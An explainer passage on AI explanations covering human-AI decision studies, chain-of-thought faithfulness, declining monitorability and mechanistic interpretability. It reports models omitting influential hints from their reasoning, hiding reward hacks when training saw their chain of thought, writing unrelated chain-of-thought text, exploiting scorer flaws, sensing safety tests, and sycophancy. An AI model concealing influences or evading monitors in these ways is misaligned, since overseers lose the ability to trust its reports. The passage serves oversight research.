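The interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. The first row shows that people do better with an AI and an explanation than on their own, but most of this benefit probably comes from the AI's answers. Only the other rows isolate what the explanation adds, which on average is very little. With an effect of 0.09, a randomly chosen person who got explanations would outscore one who got only the AI's answers about 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations had no effect.

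Even this small benefit may be overestimated. Haag rated how easily each study's methods could have distorted its result, for example because the researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups or excluded many participants afterwards. In the studies with the lowest risk, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The riskiest studies reported an effect more than five times as large, but there were only four of them. Without those four, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

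The differences between the three types of explanation in the last three rows could easily be due to chance, so they are not a good reason to choose one type over another, even though only feature attributions have an interval above zero. Haag thinks an explanation helps when its format suits the task. For instance, a counterfactual might help someone learn what to change, but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. This is plausible, but he did not test it.

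*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study covering only nine articles, found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. Haag's average covers only accuracy, not speed or long-term learning, and excludes studies that gave explanations after a task to help people with the next one. It also doesn't separate people by how much they know about AI, so the effect on lay people could be larger or smaller than 0.09.

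### Why people with an AI often do worse than the AI

It is not unusual for people to do worse than the AI that advises them, as the used-car buyers did. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on the same standardised scale, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone in that experiment, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

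The result depended on who was better at the task. When the AI was better than the people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. When the people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier experiment:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
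| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, it is hardest for explanations to improve decisions on the questions where lay people most want help, which are those they can't answer well themselves. The man with the two medicines is in this position, because he would need to know some pharmacology to notice a mistake in the explanation.

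Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern also holds for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

This time the gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation. That is more encouraging than the 2024 result, but the researchers treat it as exploratory, and the papers with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Comparing the results with those of people working alone also can't show whether people learned to spot mistakes or just agreed more often with an AI that was better than they were.

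### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had given participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had about 30 cases, one session and no practice.

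People working with an AI tended to do better than either the people or the AI alone, by 0.30, when they had both explanations and feedback. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Explanations may give people something to learn from. For example, someone who repeatedly sees the AI go wrong when it relies on a car's photographs can start to distrust verdicts based on photographs.

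This evidence is only suggestive. The interval around the 0.30 estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it includes zero. The comparison is between 24 results with feedback and 148 without, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may therefore have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues checked several such differences, but they could check only those the original papers had recorded.

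*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on feedback itself. In four experiments, people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate chatbots 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without feedback, they followed the accurate ones 38% of the time and the inaccurate ones 48%, so they had not learned which to trust.

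Jones and colleagues did not compare chatbots with and without explanations, so their results support only half of Berger's argument. To test the other half properly, researchers would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

Even if the argument is right, many lay people would not benefit, because they seldom get clear feedback. For example, a man who takes two medicines and feels fine still doesn't know whether the combination is safe. A school, however, could provide feedback by having teachers practise on a few dozen questions with known answers, including some that the chatbot gets wrong, before they rely on it.

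### What hospital staff did with explanations

Professionals know their task well, even if they know no more about machine learning than other people. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 professionals at a German hospital: 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. A program suggested changes to a staff schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off. Each participant judged six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

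Most participants liked the explanations, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice. Yet they accepted almost the same number of suggestions with explanations (4.50 out of six) as without (4.44), and were no more confident in their decisions. Eye-tracking glasses showed that with explanations, people spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice, and the typical share spent on the schedule itself fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and took the place of checking.

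That would be a serious side effect, since participants needed the schedule to judge the advice. But the study did not measure whether the suggestions were right, so it can't show that anyone made worse decisions. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect on how many suggestions people accepted.

An alternative is to show people how likely the AI is to be wrong, but the same study shows that this is hard to do well. The program also forecast how much care patients would need, with a shaded band around the forecast line that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. Participants easily found the days that needed action. But when asked for the most or least uncertain days, many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even with a note explaining how to read it. The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions, and one asked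 what to do with the uncertainty.

### Checks before believing that explanations help

A school that is choosing a chatbot, or a journalist reading a company's announcement, can check a claim that explanations improve decisions as follows.

1. Find the comparison group. It should have used the same AI without explanations. If it had no AI at all, the result mostly measures the AI.
2. Ask for the results on right and wrong advice separately. A convincing result shows people correcting more of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its right answers.
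3. Look for the scores of the AI alone and of people alone. If the AI alone beats the people who used it, an explanation can raise their score just by making them more obedient.
4. Consider what each mistake costs. Ten unnecessary calls to a pharmacist may be a good price for avoiding one dangerous combination, but an average score counts all mistakes equally.
5. Convert the gain into decisions per hundred. With thousands of participants, a gain of one decision in a hundred can be statistically significant and still not be worth the extra reading.
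6. Check how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether they published their plan in advance and how many participants they excluded. Haag treated exclusions of more than 10% as a warning sign.
7. Compare the participants with the people who will use the system. Results from ward managers may not apply to patients, and results from people who got feedback may not apply to people who never find out whether the advice was right.
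8. Disregard satisfaction, trust and confidence unless the study also measured decisions.

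## Judging a chatbot's account of its own answer

The man who asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together can type "why?" and get several fluent paragraphs, without a separate tool such as SHAP. The explanation could help him by describing what led to the answer or by giving him information he can check. Chatbots are much better at providing information to check, but it helps only if he checks it.

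### Four kinds of account

| What the user sees | How the product makes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation after the answer | The model takes in the conversation, including its own answer, and generates text that fits | The text can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one |
| A chain of thought | The model generates its working first, and each token becomes input for the next | The model can calculate things that it never writes down |
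| A summary of the chain of thought | A model condenses the working into a few lines | The summary can drop doubts and dead ends, and it inherits whatever the working left out |
| Cited evidence | Software usually adds web pages to the input, and the model writes an answer with links | The page may not support the answer, or the model may have invented the reference |

Of these, the chain of thought has the best claim to be a real account, because it comes before the answer and feeds into it. If the model writes that one medicine slows the breakdown of the other, the rest of the answer depends partly on that sentence. But the model's layers also do a lot of calculation for every token, and the results need not appear in the text.

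Most users don't see the chain of thought. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them what seems to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). An explanation written after the answer is even further removed from the calculation that produced it. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and a rater can tell whether an explanation is satisfying but not whether it matches the calculation.

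Cited evidence doesn't show why the model gave its answer either, but the man with the medicines doesn't need to know that. If the link leads to an official leaflet that names both drugs, he can use it to check whether the answer is right.

### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Nobody can compare a chatbot's account with a full record of its reasons, because no such record exists in readable form. Researchers get around this by adding a reason themselves:

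1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint in the text, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to B.
4. They check whether the written account mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

Chance complicates the third step. If a model picks B in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 40 of 100 runs with it, about 10 of those 40 answers would probably have been B anyway. In those cases, an account that leaves out the hint may be accurate.

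The test can prove that an account left out something that mattered, but it cannot prove that an account is complete, because one that mentions the hint may still omit other influences. In ordinary use, nobody knows what the influences are.

In the best-known early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

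Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long working, also often omit a hint that changed their answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported a hint test on them, and 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a Japanese explainer, gives the averages. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's chains of thought that left out the hint were about 1.4 times as long as those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. These longer chains often worked through the options one by one as if the hint had played no part.

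Newer models have scored higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a hint test on 12 reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers it influenced (7,161 of 10,276). Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in one experiment and 74.8% in the other, so much of the difference between 25% and 70% probably comes from the hints, the questions and the way of deciding what counts as a mention. It should not be read as a rise over one year. Even within *Lie to Me*, a second scoring method moved one model from 81.0% to 71.9% and another from 84.9% to 94.7%. The safer conclusion is that reasoning models left out a decisive influence about three times in ten, even in a fairly favourable test.

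### Newer models write down less of their reasoning

A hint test relies on reading a model's chain of thought, and the most capable models produce less of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought was shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The second model did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the evidence it needed was missing. Most of this difference disappeared when Astra wrote at length.

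Astra also relies less on written reasoning. With written reasoning switched off, it could do far more tasks than earlier models, including ones that require an immediate number and so leave no room to reason in the answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by how long a person would typically take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. OpenAI's card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which suggest that this time may have grown about tenfold.

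One of OpenAI's tests resembles the situation of the man with the medicines. It used health questions with a patient's opinion as the planted influence. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even long chains of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's hidden chain of thought was less open about this influence than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its final answers, which most users read, acknowledged the opinion somewhat more often.

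OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When asked to name an official from his nickname while thinking about anything else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer. That question may need only recall, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise its reasoning on a task that requires step-by-step work. Still, the example shows that a chain of thought can have little to do with the answer when the model doesn't need it to reach that answer.

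More recent work suggests that this is a trend across models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and that some later training makes them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from the AI Security Institute's own tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

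Developers can make a chatbot's written working, or chain of thought, a less reliable account of its answer by training on it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon about a small experimental run in which training took the chain of thought into account. During the run, the share of "reward hacks" (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the model left out of its chain of thought rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the chain of thought, mentions stayed roughly constant.

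A chain of thought is still useful evidence. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment that the Japanese explainer describes, a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of its cheating on tests, while one also given the chain of thought caught 95%. An admission in the chain of thought is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of an admission is only weak evidence that there is no problem, and even weaker for a user who sees only a summary. The alternative is to read the model's activations directly, which is a job for researchers.

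### Whether these accounts help people spot wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested how such accounts affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online, 25 for each of five groups. Each participant saw eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of base pay.

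One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
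| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest in the group that got no explanation, and only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than that group. The full chain of thought helped, raising acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones.

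The two-sided version had the best result on wrong answers, but the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap amounts to roughly seven judgements.

Before seeing each answer, participants also rated how well they knew the problem. False trust then looked like this:

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with time" | "I cannot solve this" |
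|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Argument for | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

People who knew the answer judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation, and had the least false trust when given a summary. These results probably rest on few judgements, because the researchers chose people who were unlikely to know the answers.

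The arguments for and against had their clearest advantage over the summary among people who might have solved the problem with more time. They cut false trust in that group from 44.9% to 35.7% and raised the share of correct judgements from 51.8% to 64.0%. Palod and colleagues suspect that tidy steps look like an expert's working, so people infer that the answer must be right. An objection interrupts that inference more than a summary does, and someone with partial knowledge can then check the disputed step. Palod and colleagues compare this to an editor who hears both the strengths and the weaknesses of a paper before deciding.

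If this account is correct, two-sided arguments should help less when people can't weigh an objection, and the last column is consistent with that. Among people who could not solve the problem, the advantage of two-sided arguments over the summary shrank to about two points of false trust, and accuracy was nearly the same (56.7% and 57.0%). The full chain of thought did slightly better than either. The man with the two medicines is probably in this group, so a list of pros and cons may not help him much unless he can take it to someone who knows pharmacology.

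Participants were poor judges of which text was most informative about the AI. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, and the chain of thought 56.5% of the time. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument after R1 gave its answer, so it could not be a record of R1's reasoning.

When participants found a chain of thought unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. When they found one helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. A chain of thought that seems unhelpful may therefore be a mild warning about the answer, but one that seems helpful is little reason to trust it.

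### Evidence, and AI-written text beside charts

Evidence is the only kind of account that users can check against facts outside the system. Jingyi Sun warns in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive and still not match how the model decided. In the thesis's fact-checking study, people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less.

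Companies may instead be tempted to add more explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tried this with the technical charts that methods such as SHAP and LIME produce. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol images of the charts and some context, and had it describe the charts in plain language. In seven scenarios, 128 people rated charts with and without the text. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26, and those who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the most.

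Truss and colleagues measured perceived understanding. They did not ask participants to predict what the model in the chart would do, and they acknowledge that their design could not assess people's mental models objectively. Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment showed how unreliable ratings of perceived understanding can be, so a higher rating could mean that people learned something or only that they felt less confused.

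The extra trust is less welcome, because GPT-5.6 Sol worked from a picture of the explanation and had no access to the model behind it. If a chart lists "Income: 0" for the refused loan applicant, the chatbot could write a fluent paragraph saying that her income made no difference. That would help her understand the chart but leave her with a worse understanding of the lender's decision.

### Four checks for a lay user

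A user can't run a proper hint test, but he can look for reasons to doubt an answer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which a chatbot's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. The experiment supports the first, second and fourth of these checks. The only evidence for the third is the false-trust study, and that evidence is thin.

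1. **Ask for sources.** The man could ask for an official leaflet or a medicines agency's page on both drugs. If the chatbot offers none, he knows that the answer rests on the model's learned patterns or on something he can't inspect. A list of sources does not show that they led to the answer, because the model may have generated the answer first and found references to match.

2. **Open them.** He should look for the sentence that supports the answer and check that it covers both medicines, the dose and people like him. This exposes invented references and pages that contradict the chatbot. It won't expose a reliable page that disagrees and that the chatbot left out, so a search of his own is worth the extra minute.

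3. **Ask for the case against.** "What would make this answer wrong?" may bring up a condition he had not mentioned, such as kidney disease. A model can generate objections to a correct answer too, so the fact that it produced some means nothing. He has to check each one, or read them to a pharmacist.

4. **Rephrase the question and ask again.** He should use a new chat with any memory of earlier chats switched off, and leave out his own opinion. If one answer is yes and the other no, at least one is wrong. He can also ask once as if he expected a yes and once as if he expected a no. If the answer follows his expectation, he has found an influence that the chatbot's explanation may never mention.

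Two matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time on such yes-or-no questions. If its mistakes were independent, it would be right twice in 64% of cases and wrong twice in 4%, so matching answers would be right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). But if it makes the same mistake however he asks, matching answers are still right only 80% of the time. Both answers come from the same weights, so the true figure is probably in between, and he can't tell where. For a combination of medicines that could hurt him, he should call the pharmacist even if the answers match.

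## Looking inside a language model

A chatbot's written explanation may leave out what produced its answer, so researchers also study the calculation itself. Whoever runs a model can easily record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates for each token. But a large model produces thousands of these numbers per token at every layer, with no labels to show what they represent.

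Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes its aim as turning a network's calculations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. The table lists the main techniques, from those that only observe the model to those that interfere with it.

| Technique | What researchers do | What they can learn |
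|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple formula to predict a known fact from activations | Whether the activations contain information about that fact |
| Logit lens | Convert a middle layer's activation into next-token probabilities | Which words the activation already favours |
| Sparse autoencoder | Split an activation into a few items from a long learned list | Concepts they had not thought to look for |
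| Natural language autoencoder | Train a model to describe an activation in words | Readable guesses about what the activation contains |
| Circuit tracing | Estimate how such concepts feed into each other and into the output | A possible route from the input to the output |
| Activation patching | Replace an activation with one from another run | Whether the output depends on that activation |

### Observing activations

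Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot's model detects that a user is a child. They collect messages from children and adults and record the model's activation for each one. They then train a probe, a formula that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, like the lender's points table. If the probe sorts new messages correctly 90% of the time, when guessing would get 50%, the activations contain something correlated with age.

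A probe finds only correlations, and only for properties that someone thought to test. A probe that seems to detect age may instead be detecting spelling mistakes. Even if it does detect age, the model may carry that information without using it to produce its answer.

A model normally converts its last layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, so it needs no training. Halfway through a sentence about the Colosseum, "Italy" might score highest at one layer and "Rome" a few layers later. The logit lens can describe an activation only as a list of tokens, and it works poorly where earlier layers represent information differently from the last one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer lens from Anthropic's fellowship programme that detects the intermediate steps of a model's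 reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. They train a second, smaller network to rebuild each activation *h* from a long list of learned patterns, called features:

$$h\approx a_1d_1+a_2d_2+\dots+a_nd_n$$

Each *d* is a feature, each *a* is its strength, and training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers then name a feature by looking up the texts in which it is strongest. If those texts are all about bridges, they call it a bridge feature.

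The rebuilt activation is only approximate, and the error can make the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with rebuilt ones usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Sparse autoencoders may have improved since then, but the list of features still leaves out whatever they fail to rebuild.

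### Swapping one activation for another

Researchers use a technique called activation patching to test whether a language model uses the information in an activation. They change the activation, keep everything else the same and see what happens to the output. The lender's software did much the same when it replaced the applicant's debt with a typical one.

Take a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Researchers would proceed like this:

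1. Run the Colosseum sentence and note the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris".
2. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but at one layer replace the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved one from the last token of "Eiffel Tower".
4. Let the later layers calculate as usual, and note the new probabilities.
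5. Repeat with other layers and tokens.

The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Replaced activation | Probability of "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0% |
| "The", middle layer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Landmark's last token, middle layer | 0.20 | 0.60 | 62% |
| Landmark's last token, last layer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0% |
| "of", last layer | 0.01 | 0.90 | 100% |

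The last column shows how far the swap moved the model from its Colosseum answer towards its Eiffel Tower answer, in which "Paris" has 0.90 and "Rome" 0.01:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{d_{\text{swap}}-d_{\text{Colosseum}}}{d_{\text{Eiffel}}-d_{\text{Colosseum}}},\qquad d=\ln\frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Rome})}$$

Here *d* is −4.50 for the Colosseum sentence and 4.50 for the Eiffel Tower sentence, a difference of 9.00. After the middle-layer swap at the landmark, *d* is 1.10, which is 5.60 above the Colosseum value, so the effect is 5.60 / 9.00, or 62%.

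Researchers could have predicted every result in the table from how language models work, except the one for the middle-layer swap at the landmark. A model calculates a token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the activation at "The" is identical in both sentences and swapping it changes nothing. Swapping the last-layer activation at the landmark has no effect either, because no later layer can carry the change to the end of the sentence. The last-layer activation at "of" produces the next-token probabilities by itself, so swapping it has to give "Paris".

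Unlike a probe, it proves that the model's answer in this sentence depends on that activation, and that the activation contains something that differs between the two landmarks and pushes the answer towards one city or the other.

But the activation may only identify the landmark, with later layers supplying the city, so the swap does not show that the model stores the fact "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" at that spot. Researchers could check by making the same swap in the prompt "The Colosseum is made mainly of". If the answer changes from "stone" to "iron", the activation carries more than the name of a city.

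A single swap also can't rule out other routes to the answer. If a swap fails, the activation may still matter, because the model could hold the same information elsewhere. Mixing two runs also creates an artificial state that may never occur in normal use. Good experiments therefore include comparisons. Swapping in the activation from another Roman landmark should leave the answer at "Rome", and a random change of the same size should not produce "Paris". The evidence is stronger if the swap works for many landmarks and differently worded sentences.

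### Tracing a circuit

Patching gets laborious when researchers don't know where to look. For a ten-token sentence in a 50-layer model, they could swap activations at 500 places, or at nearly 125,000 pairs of places. Circuit tracing narrows the search. Researchers split the activations into features, estimate how strongly each feature influences later ones, and draw the strongest links as a graph leading from the input to one particular output.

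In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the next, its activations already contained possible rhymes such as "rabbit". A reader could not tell from the finished poem whether the model had chosen the rhyme early or only when it reached the last word.

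The graph depends on stand-ins for the model's real parts. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses three kinds of trained stand-in to cover the different components of each layer in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If a stand-in behaves differently from the part it replaces, the graph may show a route that the original model never uses. Researchers therefore treat a link in the graph as a prediction and test it by changing the corresponding activation in the original model.

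### Turning activations into text

Lists of features and graphs still need an expert to read them. They "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it. In May 2026 the company published a method whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study and train them as a pair:

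1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. The training program measures the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
4. It adjusts the second copy to rebuild more accurately, and rewards the first for descriptions that make rebuilding easier.

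The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in an activation if someone can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score this by comparison with always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{error of guessing the average}}$$

If guessing the average activation gives an error of 10 and rebuilding the activations from the text gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text did not account for 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

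The rebuilding error does not measure whether the text is readable, and in early experiments some pairs drifted into garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising descriptions that strayed too far from the style of those summaries. They had asked that model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it read a passage, and they acknowledge that this built unknown biases into the descriptions.

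They also checked whether the two copies were using a private code, with information hidden in the choice or order of words. A paraphrase would have destroyed such a code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

Anthropic has used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian long before the answer began, and in one case before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

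In a harder test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with the descriptions could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. One of the sparse autoencoder's features corresponded to chocolate in recipes, but none corresponded to the underlying idea of exploiting the scoring system. The model that wrote the descriptions had an advantage because it began as a copy of the investigated model, with the same hidden training in its weights.

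### Readable text can be false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false claims, and that more training did not make these less frequent. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single statements.

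They could measure these errors only because they had the original passage to compare with. No such record exists for a claim about what the model was "thinking". The describing model is itself a black box that might infer things the activation doesn't contain, just as a chatbot can invent a plausible reason for its answer. An activation may also hold information that the describing model can't put into words.

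Researchers can check the descriptions indirectly by changing the situation and seeing whether the descriptions change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with signs that Claude had recognised a safety test. In one test, Claude declined to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of conversations had descriptions of this sort, and in seven of those ten sets Claude never mentioned the suspicion in its text. Signs of suspicion generally became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The percentages can be used to compare tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model "believed" anything.

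A better check is to edit the description and see whether the model's output changes to match. In the rabbit couplet, the researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, a user asked Claude for an odd number, but it gave even ones because hidden instructions promised a reward for them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than a random change did. These results are good evidence that some descriptions capture something the model uses, although the even-number behaviour was so fragile that the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

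Checking the descriptions against other techniques also helps. In one audit, Claude used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A circuit trace supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92".

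All this takes a lot of computation. Describing the activations of a 300-token answer at a single layer takes about 150,000 tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for conversations much longer than 10,000 tokens. For the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

### Can a short explanation of a huge model exist?

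Some researchers think the field is aiming at something impossible. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott note that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If so short a text could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. Rudin similarly argued, in the case of lenders, that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it.

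A shorter explanation has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are. They also cite a 2023 project in which researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one narrow task. The resulting explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They also note that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of single molecules.

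In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Potts (2025) replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. Still, he conceded that he could not name a success for interpretability in AI safety. For example, when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it, as far as the public knows, without looking at the model's activations.

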